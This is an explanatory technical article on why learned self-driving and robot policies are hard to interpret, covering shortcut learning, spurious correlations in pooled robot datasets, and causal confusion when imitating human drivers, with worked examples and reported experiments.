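# Why learned driving and robot systems are hard to understand and trust: accidental correlations and sensitivity to noise

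## Learned perception and control, and what makes them hard to read

Self-driving cars and many newer robots use neural networks to control how they move. A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training program sets these numbers by adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs match a set of examples or earn a high score through trial and error. Engineers call the result a policy, which is the function that maps what a vehicle or robot observes to what it does. A policy can drive well for a long time without anyone being able to tell which features of the scene its decisions depend on, or how it will act in a new scene. People call this inscrutability, and in a moving vehicle it matters mainly because it can hide a reliance on accidental correlations and a sensitivity to noise.

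One fault is reliance on accidental correlations, statistical links in the training data that have no causal basis. Suppose that in most of the recorded drives the car stopped at red lights behind another car. Brake lights ahead then predict stopping about as well as the red signal does, and the network may learn to rely on them instead. This shortcut fails when the car reaches a red light with no car ahead, and the car drives through. The shortcut and the right rule score equally well in training as long as they give the same answers, so the score can't show which one the network learned. Training on human driving adds a variant called causal confusion, in which the policy mistakes something that accompanies or results from the driver's action for its cause.

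The other fault is sensitivity to noise. Corruptions such as fog, glare, blur or a dead camera alter the network's input, and a disturbance that a human driver would barely notice can change the steering or braking. An attacker can cause a larger error with a smaller change by searching for a worst-case perturbation, the small change to the input that moves the output furthest. Tests on clean images therefore do not show whether the network will behave well on slightly different ones.

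### From a camera frame to the steering wheel

Picture a cyclist riding towards a parked van, 20 metres ahead of a self-driving car. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, divides the classical design into five modules, and the camera frame passes through them in order:

1. Sensing. The camera supplies a grid of colour values. Lidar, a laser scanner, adds distances, and radar adds speeds.
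2. Perception. Software picks out the objects, so that the cyclist becomes a box at a certain place with the label "cyclist".
3. Prediction. Another program forecasts where each object will be over the next few seconds. Here it ought to forecast a swerve around the van.
4. Planning. The planner chooses a path and a speed that leave the cyclist room.
5. Control. A controller converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands, by which time the next frame has arrived.

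Errors pass from one module to the next. If the perception module misclassifies a traffic light, to use Kapse's example, the car may plan a path into a collision even though every later module works correctly. Information is also lost between modules, because a box and a label leave out the rest of the scene, perhaps including the cyclist's glance over one shoulder. But an engineer investigating a near miss can inspect what passed between the modules and find out whether the box, the forecast or the path was wrong.

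End-to-end driving replaces those fixed hand-overs with one jointly trained network that turns sensor data into a planned path or, in some designs, directly into steering and acceleration. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) explain in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* that, during joint training, the correction for an error in the final output flows back through the whole network to the raw input, so every internal stage adapts to the driving task as a whole. No stage has to produce anything that a person would recognise as a box or a forecast. According to *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Motion Planning and Control* (2021), one cannot cleanly separate the parts of such a network that extract features from the parts that control the car.

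In practice, the two designs now overlap. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, points out in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that "end-to-end" describes how a system is trained, not how it is laid out. Engineers can therefore train a network with distinct modules end to end, as Waymo does. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and learned numerical summaries, a slower model that reasons about odd scenes such as a burning vehicle, and a decoder that turns the output of both into predictions and a path. A separate onboard layer then checks the path.

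Nebot and Berrio Perez report that in 2024 Tesla replaced thousands of lines of handwritten code with a single network in version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Wayve and Waabi take the same approach, and Rivian and the partnership between Mercedes-Benz and Nvidia have similar plans. Kapse reports that modular designs are still widespread in industry.

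Waymo told Axios that pure end-to-end systems do not meet its safety bar at the scale on which it operates. Waymo has the most driverless experience of any company, but Axios notes that the standards it recommends favour a company with a long head start. Understanding AI suspects that the designs differ less than either side admits, and points out that Wayve's own diagram of its system contains a "safety expert sub-system".

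### Two training objectives

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the recorded actions of an expert, usually a human driver. Write o for an observation, a for the action that the expert took, θ for the parameters and π(o; θ) for the policy's action. With N recorded pairs and a measure of error ℓ, such as the squared difference in steering angle, training looks for the θ that achieves

minimum over θ of (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ( π(oᵢ; θ), aᵢ )

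If the human steered three degrees left at some moment and the network outputs one degree left, training adjusts the parameters to shrink the gap.

Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The policy acts, usually in a simulator, and collects a reward rₜ at each step t. Training looks for

maximum over θ of E[ Σₜ rₜ ]

where E stands for the average over the drives that the policy itself produces. A designer might grant one point for each metre of progress and deduct a thousand for a collision.

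Developers commonly use both imitation and reinforcement learning. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a sequence in which imitating good human driving yields a competent baseline, and reinforcement learning on rare and dangerous cases, many of them synthetic, then improves it. Neither method's formula has a term for the reason behind an action, because imitation measures agreement with the expert and reinforcement learning counts points. A policy that brakes for the red light can therefore earn exactly the same score as one that brakes for the brake lights ahead.

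Another gap in the imitation formula is that it averages only over situations that somebody recorded. Any difference between the situations in training and those in use is a distribution shift. Outside events can cause one, such as the first snowfall or a mechanic mounting the camera at a new angle, but so can the policy itself. Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so their recordings contain few views from the edge of the road. A small steering error takes the car towards such a view, where its training gives little guidance, and the next error is likely to be larger. Robohub's *DART noise injection for robust imitation learning* calls these compounding errors. Pomerleau had already warned in *ALVINN*, the paper on an early road-following network, that training must include examples of how to recover from a mistake. Reinforcement learning reduces this mismatch, as *Learning hierarchical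 behavior and motion planning for autonomous driving* (2020) observes, because the policy practises on the situations that its own actions create. However, a simulator that differs from the road introduces a new mismatch.

Such drift can appear only in a closed-loop test, in which the policy's actions determine what it observes next. An open-loop test compares the policy's planned paths with a recorded human drive. The plan never moves the car, so errors cannot compound. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) likens open-loop testing to stepping into a video replay, in which the surrounding traffic moves but does not react to the car.

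Some newer policies are built on models that already handle images and text. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes images and a written instruction and outputs actions for a robot or vehicle. Understanding AI describes a similar system, Waymo's research prototype EMMA, which is built on Google's Gemini model and maps camera images directly to planned paths. EMMA handled complicated scenes well, such as a police officer directing traffic around a crash, but its spatial reasoning was poor and it needed a lot of computing power. Waymo's commercial cars therefore use this sort of model alongside the faster encoder rather than replacing it.

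### ALVINN

The network in Pomerleau's paper, ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), is small enough to show what "hard to read" means. It steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. Most of its 1,217 input values came from a camera image of 30 by 32 points, and the rest came from a coarser laser range finder image and a single unit for the brightness of the road. These values fed 29 hidden units, simple calculating elements between input and output, which in turn fed 46 outputs. Forty-five of the outputs represented turns from sharp left to sharp right, and the van followed whichever was most active.

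Pomerleau trained the system on 1,200 artificial road pictures. On new artificial pictures, it chose a turn within two steps of the correct one about 90 per cent of the time. It also drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second in sunny autumn weather. Training took half an hour, whereas other groups at the university had needed many months of programming and tuning by hand to reach a similar standard. By 1992, the system could learn from a human driver in under five minutes and drive at up to 55 miles per hour (Pomerleau, 1992, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*).

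The road-brightness unit indicated whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image, and one output had to indicate the same for the current image. The two almost always agree, so the network would have simply copied the input to the output. To prevent this, Pomerleau fed the input unit random values during the early stages of training. He had spotted the shortcut beforehand, which is much easier to do in a network with 1,217 inputs than in one with a billion.

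### Three senses of inscrutability

People call networks like this black boxes, and they mean at least three different things by it.

People who call a learned system hard to read sometimes mean that no written specification exists of what the network learned. Pomerleau counted it as an advantage that the data, not the programmer, determined which image features mattered. Without anyone specifying these features, his network ALVINN developed hidden units that responded to whole road shapes when it was trained on roads of one fixed width, and to a single road edge when it was trained on roads of many widths. A safety reviewer therefore has no written version of the network's rule to compare with the intended one.

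A second complaint is that the individual parameters have no readable meaning. ALVINN had more than 36,000 connections, each with its own strength; Waibel's lecture *ALVINN* gives 3,994 for a later version. What the network has learned is spread across these connections, and no single one stands for "road edge". For the same reason, according to the University of Michigan-Dearborn's *AI's mysterious ‘black box’ problem, explained*, nobody could trace why a self-driving car struck a pedestrian when it should have braked.

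Neural networks can be partly understood through inspection and experiment. Pomerleau insists in his thesis that they are "not just black boxes", and his diagrams of connection strengths show which parts of the image excite which hidden units. When he replaced the range finder's signal with a constant picture of an empty road, the driving did not get noticeably worse, so the network could follow a road well enough without that sensor. Such findings take work, though, and a modern network has much more to examine. A commentary in Communications of the ACM rejects the phrase "black box" altogether, arguing that we know exactly how deep learning works. We do know the arithmetic and the training procedure, but that knowledge doesn't show whether a particular car brakes for the light or for the car in front.

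The last sense is that someone who tests the network instead of reading it cannot try every input, and any test drive, however long, covers only a tiny fraction of them. If each point of ALVINN's camera image could only be black or white, there would be about 10 to the power 289 possible images. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, a listener's notes on an October 2025 talk by Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, describes a modern system that takes in 30 seconds of video from seven cameras at 36 frames per second. Together with maps, motion data and sound, this comes to some two billion input units. The output is two units, the next steering and the next acceleration. Elluswamy's slide says that the network must learn "the correct causal mapping" from these inputs to the outputs.

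### What ordinary control software offers

Pomerleau left the lowest level of control, the motor commands that carry out a chosen turn, to a conventional PID controller. It computes each command by multiplying the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change each by a fixed number and adding the results. An engineer can explain what each of the three numbers does and, given a model of the vehicle, work out beforehand whether the steering will settle or oscillate. Larger hand-written programs lack this transparency, but they usually have written requirements, and a reader can find the line containing a rule such as "brake if the gap is under ten metres". These programs have as many possible inputs as a network, but because the threshold is visible, a tester can focus on gaps slightly above and below ten metres.

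Large conventional programs can also be hard to understand. Waymo's early system used separate modules for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and noticing when a light turned green, and the company now describes the result as "modular spaghetti" that becomes unmaintainable at scale. Rules for rare situations accumulate over the years, and different situations call for different interactions between modules, so even a readable program can behave in ways that none of its programmers foresaw. Elluswamy says in Understanding AI's report that Tesla used to prefer explicit modules because they were "so much easier to debug", but gave them up because human values were so hard to write down as code. Still, an investigator can check a conventional program line by line against what it was meant to do, and a trained network has no equivalent text to check.

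### The tanks and the bridge

The best-known story about a network learning the wrong thing is probably not true. In it, the US Army trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network classified every photograph correctly, even those the researchers had held back from training, but failed on a new batch. Somebody then noticed that all the pictures with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and all the pictures without tanks on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather instead of tanks.

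*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions of the story about a neural network that learned to detect tanks from an accidental feature of the photos, finds no original source, only authors who cite one another or nobody. The versions contradict each other on nearly every point. In some, the tanks were photographed in sunshine, and in others under clouds. In still others, the network relied on the time of day or the way a laboratory developed the film. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, critics of AI research, called the story a "legend" in a 1992 article, but Hubert Dreyfus repeated it in a book that year without using that word.

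In the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and colleagues at Philco-Ford ran a real project of roughly this kind, building a layered classifier to find tanks in aerial photographs. By Kanal's account, it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, and the group's image processing removed absolute brightness, the cue in question. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk on tank detection at about that time and suggesting from the audience that the network had merely separated a bright picture from a dim one. The essay conjectures that people retold Fredkin's suggestion as a finding, while secrecy kept any rebuttal out of print. The link between the talk Fredkin attended and Kanal's project is a guess, but the case against the usual story does not depend on it.

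In Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, Pomerleau recounts riding in a Humvee controlled by the neural network ALVINN in 1991. As the Humvee approached a bridge, it suddenly swerved, and he grabbed the wheel in time. He had to test the network's responses to many images in the laboratory before he found that it had been using the grass along the roadside to tell which way the road ran. It swerved at the bridge because there was no grass there.

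## How accidental correlations in the data enter a network

ALVINN's training images did not show that roadside grass was the wrong thing to follow. Grass and road appeared together throughout the recordings because of where and how the recordings were made, which is how many accidental correlations arise.

### What counts as a shortcut

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, give a definition that fits cars as well as the robot arms they study. They treat each observation as the product of underlying factors. Write u for the task-relevant factors, which cause the right action y, and v for all the others. For an arm that has to put a cup on a plate, u includes the instruction and the position of the cup, while v includes the camera's viewpoint and the colour of the wall. The right action depends on u alone:

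p(y | u, v) = p(y | u)

In the training data, however, u and v may depend on each other:

p_train(u, v) ≠ p_train(u) · p_train(v)

If somebody filmed every cup from the left and every spoon from the right, the viewpoint predicts the object and therefore the action, although it causes neither. A policy π has learned a shortcut when its output depends on v:

π(y | u, v) ≠ π(y | u)

The action changes when v changes, even if u stays fixed. This can also happen when a network learns from reward instead of imitating an expert, if v happens to correlate with reward.

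In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) use this definition to test vision-language-action models. They train a policy on task A with cue A and on task B with cue B, then swap the cues. When instructed to do task A in the presence of cue B, a policy that follows the instruction does task A, while one that relies on a shortcut does task B.

### Why held-out data from the same source cannot expose it

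Developers usually set aside a random part of their data and test the network on it. This shows whether the network has memorised its examples, but not whether it relies on a shortcut, because a random split preserves the dependence between u and v in both parts.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy example. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures that followed the same pattern, but no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned location. At least three rules fit the original pictures: go by shape, go by location, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All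 three also give the same answers on held-out pictures with the same pattern, so accuracy on those pictures can't show which rule the network learned. The paper also describes a real case, a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there.

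Robot tests can also hide a policy's reliance on accidental correlations. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a robot policy trained and tested without instructions succeeded in 44.6 per cent of attempts on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8 per cent for the same model with instructions. The test scenes resembled the training scenes so closely that the scene alone was nearly enough to identify the task. Someone who saw only the 47.8 per cent result could assume that the robot was following instructions. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that some policies carried out a scene's usual training task even when the instruction named a different task or was empty.

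### Why networks learn the easy feature first

When a shortcut and the right rule fit the data equally well, the training procedure determines which one the network learns, and it tends to favour the simpler one. Researchers call this simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured it with composite pictures that had a handwritten digit in the top half and a photograph of a vehicle in the bottom half. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to sort the pictures almost perfectly. Four standard image networks all relied on the digit alone. Randomly shuffling the vehicle halves didn't change the results, but after the digits were shuffled the networks did no better than guessing. Yet one of the four got 95.4 per cent right when trained on the vehicles alone, so it was able to learn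 them.

The digit was still a slightly better predictor than the vehicle, which might explain why the network relied on it. Shah and colleagues therefore built artificial data in which the simple feature gave the right answer only 95 per cent of the time, while each complicated feature always gave the right answer. Small networks still relied on the simple feature, and their accuracy stayed at about 95 per cent. These data sets are stylised, and the paper's extension of the result to ordinary data is a conjecture. But *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion with more natural images, finding that how easily a network can extract a feature may matter more than how well the feature predicts.

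Features that vary more also have an advantage. Xing and colleagues show why for a simple policy, a weighted sum w₁u + w₂v plus a constant, trained on squared error with both weights starting at zero. The first adjustment to each weight is proportional to the covariance of its feature with the right action, Cov(y, u) or Cov(y, v). If the values of v are spread ten times as far apart, Cov(y, v) grows tenfold, so the weight on v initially grows ten times as fast. Moving a camera changes nearly every pixel, whereas a new instruction may change one word. Xing and colleagues suspect that this is why robot policies so often follow the camera image instead of the instruction.

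Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) prove in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that, in linear networks, a feature learned early can keep its lead to the end of training. The remaining error along each feature shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where t is training time, η is the step size and λ is larger for features that mark out the biggest clusters of examples. If 95 per cent of the pictures of waterbirds have water behind them, the network learns the water first. If the pictures within a cluster also differ enough, the water still has more weight than the bird when training ends. The proofs don't cover larger networks, but experiments with an ordinary image network gave matching results.

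In robot policies, the easy feature is often colour. Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Up Strategically*, trained six policies on data in which, for instance, every star was blue and every cup was red. They then asked for a blue cup when only a blue star and a red cup were on the table. The policies mostly reached for the star. Across all such pairings, colour had the most influence, though it tied with object type in one policy, and size and the verb usually had the least. In driving, the car's own speed can be an easy feature.

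### Two data sets that never overlap

The dependence between u and v often arises because no laboratory can record enough robot data alone, so researchers pool their datasets. The largest open collection, Open X-Embodiment, holds more than a million recorded episodes. Xing and colleagues examined 27 of its sub-datasets and found that only 165 of about 182,000 tasks occurred in more than one. Each laboratory had its own room, cameras and tasks. In simulation, the researchers instructed three policies trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three instead picked up a Coke can, a task from a different sub-dataset.

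How much does the viewpoint reveal about the task in such a pool? Xing and colleagues work this out for two sub-datasets of equal size. Within each set u and v are independent, and the sets have no value of u or v in common. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The entropy H of a factor is the number of bits needed on average to pin down its value: 0 if it has only one value, 2 if it has four equally common ones. The mutual information I(u; v) is the number of bits about u that one gets from knowing v. Dividing it by the average of the two entropies gives a normalised figure,

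Ī = 2 I(u; v) / (H(u) + H(v)),

which is 0 when the factors are independent and 1 when each determines the other.

To pin down u in the pooled data, one must first find out which set the example came from. That takes 1 bit, because the sets are equally large. Then one must find the value within that set, so

H(u) = 1 + (H(u₁) + H(u₂)) / 2,

and the same goes for v. Since no viewpoint occurs in both sets, v gives away the set, which is worth 1 bit about u. Inside a set v gives no further help, because the factors are independent there. So I(u; v) = 1. Let C be the sum of the four within-set entropies, H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂). Then H(u) + H(v) = 2 + C/2, and

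Ī = 2 / (2 + C/2) = 4 / (C + 4).

With one viewpoint and one object in each set, C is 0 and the figure is 1, so the viewpoint determines the object completely. With four viewpoints and four objects in each set, every entropy is 2 bits, C is 8 and the figure falls to 0.33.

The apparent improvement comes entirely from the larger denominator, and the leak is still exactly 1 bit. The added variety does help in practice, because the viewpoint now narrows the choice to four objects instead of one, and the policy must use other information to choose among them. But the viewpoint still rules out the other four objects, so a policy that relies on it will fail when one of those four appears in front of the wrong camera.

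Removing the leak takes overlap. For each set, take the share of its examples whose u also occurs in the other set, and do the same for v. The sum K of these four shares runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 4 (everything in common). Xing and colleagues derive the bound

Ī ≤ (4 − K) / (C + 4 − K).

When K = 0, this is the earlier result. For any K below 4, more variety lowers the bound, but never to zero. The bound is zero at K = 4, regardless of variety.

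The bound holds only if the shared values are about equally common in both sets, a condition the proof does not state. Suppose that 99 per cent of one set shows a cup and 99 per cent of it comes from the left camera, while 99 per cent of the other set shows a spoon and 99 per cent of it comes from the right camera. Every value occurs in both sets, so K is 4 and the formula gives zero, but the true leak is 0.86 bits. Adding a few recordings from the other camera to each set will therefore not reduce the leak much.

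### Bridging data on a real arm

Xing and colleagues tested the idea on a real robot arm with two cameras. They took π0, a VLA that the company Physical Intelligence had trained on a large body of robot data, and trained it further on two sets of 20 demonstrations. Each set had a different target object and was filmed with a different camera. The researchers then swapped the cameras and ran ten trials per condition. People watched videos of the trials and scored each one from 0 (no sign of a shortcut) to 1 (the robot clearly went for the wrong object).

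| Training data | Success with swapped cameras | Shortcut score |
|---|---|---|
| The two original sets | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Plus a third object, filmed from both viewpoints | 0.75 | 0 |
| Plus synthetic images from the other viewpoint | 0.55 | 0.15 |

The third object links the two sets by appearing in both. If it makes up half of each, the leak falls from 1 bit to half a bit and the normalised figure from 1 to 0.4. The shortcut vanished even though half the leak remained. A plausible reason is that the viewpoint alone no longer determined the right action, even in training. Each camera was now paired with two objects, so a policy that ignored the instruction would make mistakes, and training would correct them. Once the policy had learned to use the instruction for the third object, it could do the same for the other two.

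The researchers made the synthetic images with a program that redraws a scene as it would look through another camera. This requires no new recordings, so it can be used with an old data set. With so few trials, the difference between 0.75 and 0.55 may be due to chance, but the gap between either figure and 0.20 is less likely to be.

More variety in the data can also strengthen an accidental correlation. In a simulation with ten tasks, Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own viewpoint. MiniVLA, a smaller VLA that had passed some of the swapped tests before, now failed all of them. Picking one task out of ten takes 3.3 bits of information. With two viewpoints, each shared by five tasks, the viewpoint supplied 1 bit and the policy had to get the other 2.3 elsewhere. With ten viewpoints, the viewpoint supplied all 3.3, so the policy needed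 nothing else to identify the task. The second data set was five times as diverse by the usual count, but the result depended on whether the viewpoint varied independently of the task.

In one sub-dataset of Open X-Embodiment, recorded in a laboratory at Berkeley, the background changed during the day as people moved about. The task also changed over the day, so the background became accidentally correlated with the task.

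### When context is evidence

An object's surroundings can still help a network detect it, since cars are more likely to appear on roads. *Context-Aware Feature-Fusion for Co-occurring Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that detectors make too little use of such links, such as the one between pedestrians and crossings, and that context helps most with small or partly hidden objects.

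The equation p(y | u, v) = p(y | u) assumes that u is fully visible, so it doesn't rule out using the road, which belongs to v, when u is partly hidden. When a van hides most of a cyclist, the camera captures only part of u, and the surroundings provide real information about the rest. A grey smudge 150 metres ahead is more likely to be a car if it is on the road than on a roof, and a good detector should take that into account.

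Context becomes a shortcut when it overrides clear evidence or substitutes for missing evidence. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that failed to recognise a cow on a beach, and one that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. People also recognise things faster where they expect them, but they cope much better when the usual context is missing. So a fair test of a car detector includes a car parked on a lawn and an empty road.

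How widely a correlation holds also matters. Cars keep to roads nearly everywhere, but the correlation between a chore and a camera angle holds only in the laboratory. Even a reliable correlation creates a risk in driving. Pedestrians are rare on motorways, so a detector that relies heavily on context is least able to detect them there, where a miss would be deadly.

### Whether larger data sets help

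The obvious remedy is more data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, work out when it should succeed. They model training as a search for the rule with the lowest total cost

L + N · D,

where L is the complexity of the rule, N the number of examples and D the average misfit per example. A shortcut has a small L. The right rule, with its larger L, wins only once N exceeds

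(L_right − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_right).

If the shortcut fits the training data as well as the right rule does, the denominator is zero and no amount of data is enough. A few examples of red lights with no car ahead would make the denominator positive, and the more of them there are, the less data the network needs to learn the right rule. Marty and colleagues also find that when N is very large, a network can learn complicated cues that identify its particular training environment, which improve its score there but mislead it in a new one. In their experiments with coloured, watermarked digits, networks switched from rule to rule much as the formula predicts, though nobody has shown this for anything as large as a driving system.

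Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, tried collecting more demonstrations as a remedy on a real robot arm that had to put a named object into a named container. In the demonstrations, the operator always reached for the right object, so it always filled the wrist camera's view, and the arm always lifted after the gripper closed. Increasing the number of these demonstrations from 125 to 1,000 raised the success rate from 30 to 48 per cent. But a distracting object near the wrist camera still drew the arm away in 66 per cent of trials, down from 74, and the arm still lifted after closing on nothing in 80 per cent, down from 86.

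Liu and colleagues then changed the data by inserting distracting objects into the wrist-camera images, writing more precise instructions, and adding relabelled pieces of random and failed movements. With these changes, 125 demonstrations worked as well as 1,000 had before. With 1,000, success reached 96 per cent, and the two kinds of failure fell to 14 and 18 per cent. When the researchers put the distracting objects anywhere in the picture, including in the gripper's path, success fell slightly below the original level, because the recorded movement was no longer the right one. Taking away the wrist camera removed most of the distraction but cut success from 42 to 26 per cent.

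Other work from 2026 had similar results. Qi and colleagues used their ranking to collect extra demonstrations for the parts of an instruction that policies neglect. When every part of the instruction varied, 400 demonstrations chosen this way beat 800 chosen by other methods. For one policy, however, the approach did worse than random choice on verbs combined with sizes (51 per cent against 68). In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), practising with one object in up to 16 scenes raised success in unseen scenes by as much as 36.5 percentage points, but success with unseen objects improved only when the robot practised with more objects. *EgoVerse* (2026), which uses recordings of people at work, found that once a dataset reaches a certain size, new scenes help more than further recordings of old ones, although it mostly measured prediction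 error rather than robot performance.

Data with the right kind of variety is hard to collect. *PAIR* (2026) points out that recording from many carefully measured viewpoints takes extra time and labour, and that existing datasets often have few viewpoints or an uneven spread of them. *The Moving Eye* (2026) proposes having a second arm move the camera during recording, so that no viewpoint is consistently paired with one task.

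Robot datasets keep growing. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), the company Generalist AI has trained on more than 270,000 hours of robot data and reports that validation error falls steadily as the amount of data grows. This is an encouraging sign of skill, but it is little evidence that a network avoids shortcuts if the validation data come from the same source as the training data. *Physical AI* also notes that validation error does not yet reliably predict success on a real robot.

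Whether a network learns a shortcut depends on the model as well as the data. Gerigk and colleagues trained several VLAs on the same two simulated tasks, each tied to its own camera angle, then swapped the angles. π0 attempted the wrong task in 99 per cent of trials and its successor π0.5 in all of them. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did, although it completed the right task only 10 per cent of the time. SmolVLA did take shortcuts when the researchers replaced its image-and-text model with another. In the early layers of the networks they examined, the image pulled the action towards the shortcut, and SmolVLA was the best at using the instruction to correct this in later layers. But on a real robot, with both the colour of a cup and a towel in the background tied to the task, SmolVLA took the shortcut in 27.5 per cent of trials in which these cues were swapped.

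Gerigk and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no new recordings. During training, they attach a small classifier that predicts the task from the image features, and they adjust those features to make the prediction harder. This makes the image a less reliable indicator of the task, so the model can learn more easily from the instruction. For π0, success on the crossed pairs rose from 0 to 48 per cent, with almost no drop on the original pairs. For π0.5, the method failed in one of three training runs, and average success on the original pairs fell from 66 to 45 per cent. All the experiments used only two tasks, and checking whether the remedy had worked required knowing beforehand which cue to cross.

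## Learning from human drivers and mistaking effects for causes

In the robot data, camera angles correlated with tasks because of how each laboratory made its recordings. In driving data, driving itself creates accidental correlations, because the driver's actions change what the cameras and instruments show a moment later. A network trained to imitate the driver can use these changes to predict the next action, and it then brakes in response to an effect of earlier braking.

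### The light on the dashboard

The standard example is a hypothetical car in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, and the other the same image with the dashboard masked. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both networks reproduce the recorded actions well, but only the one with the masked dashboard drives well on the road, because the other has learned to brake when the light is on. The paper's experiments recreate this problem in simple games and control tasks.

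A causal graph, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect, shows where the correlation comes from. The observation at time t, Xₜ, consists of features such as a pedestrian's position and the state of the light, and Aₜ is the driver's action. The previous observation and action, Xₜ₋₁ and Aₜ₋₁, have arrows to every feature of the present observation. Only some of those features, including the pedestrian's position but not the state of the light, have an arrow to the present action.

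The brake light and the driver's action are still correlated because both depend on the same past events. For example, a pedestrian stepped out a moment ago, so the driver braked and the light came on. The driver keeps braking because the pedestrian is still in the road. Statisticians use the term "confounder" for a common cause like this, which makes two things correlate even though neither causes the other.

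### Observing the light and setting it

Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, and the driver brakes in 100 of them, in five spells of 20 frames each. The light follows the brake with a delay of one frame. It is therefore on in 100 frames, and the driver is braking in 95 of those. In the 900 frames with the light off, the driver is braking in five. So

p(brake | light on) = 0.95

p(brake | light off) ≈ 0.006

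Imitation learning fits probabilities like these, which describe what occurs together in the recording. The expression p(A | do(X = x)) means something else. It is the probability of A when somebody sets X to x from outside, which removes all the arrows into X and leaves the rest of the graph alone. If a mechanic rewired the bulb so that it was always on, or took it out, the driver would still brake for the same pedestrians:

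p(brake | do(light on)) = p(brake | do(light off)) = 0.10

A policy that brakes only when the light is on agrees with the driver in 990 of the 1,000 frames. It is wrong in the five frames where braking starts and the five where braking has just stopped. But when this policy controls the car, the light is off at first, so the car never brakes and the light stays off.

This is how extra input can make a policy worse. Given enough data, another input can't worsen the fit to recordings of the expert, because training can ignore it. That guarantee no longer holds once the policy is driving, because its own actions then control the light, which no longer has anything to do with pedestrians. Testing on held-out recordings doesn't expose the problem, because the expert was driving in those too. Masking the dashboard removes the easy predictor, so training has to find another one. De Haan and colleagues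 also prove, under mild assumptions, that a model can give the right p(A | do(X)) for every X only if it has identified the right causes.

### Games that display the last move

De Haan and colleagues measured the effect on five tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car has to get up a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning. In one version of each task, the imitating policy also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a small digit on the game screen. In the other version, random noise replaced the number, and the game screen had no digit. Both versions used the same demonstrations and network designs.

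All the policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations, and in Pong the error was lower with the digit than without it. But the policies scored lower with the digit when they played the games. In an early version of the paper, de Haan and colleagues report average scores of 15.0 without the digit and −4.0 with it in Pong, 80.9 and 24.8 in UpNDown, and 39.5 and 30.5 in Enduro. Across the tasks, policies that received the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to catch up or never caught up. The researchers added the confounder themselves, so these results show that the effect exists and can be large, but not how often it occurs in practice.

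### Better prediction and worse driving

A driving experiment shows the same pattern, though it was not designed to test for it. In *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) trained policies on 2.5 million frames of driving by the built-in navigation system of the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The policies received the front camera image and a computed overhead view of nearby cars and pedestrians. In some versions, the overhead view also included the car's own recent positions. The researchers tested each version in eight places not used in training, with ten runs of about ten minutes of game time in each place. If the car was stuck for 30 seconds, the game's own driver intervened.

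| Overhead view | Own past positions | Prediction error on held-out data | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with the car | No | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |
| Turns with the car | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| North always up | No | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 | 2.46 |
| North always up | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 | 6.60 |

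With the past positions, the policies predicted the expert's actions better but drove much worse. Wang and colleagues do not give a unit for the distance. If it is metres, the averages were probably calculated in different ways, because the distance does not match the intervention rate. A rate of 1.30 interventions per 100 metres would mean one every 77 metres. Comparisons within a column are still valid, although results varied widely between runs.

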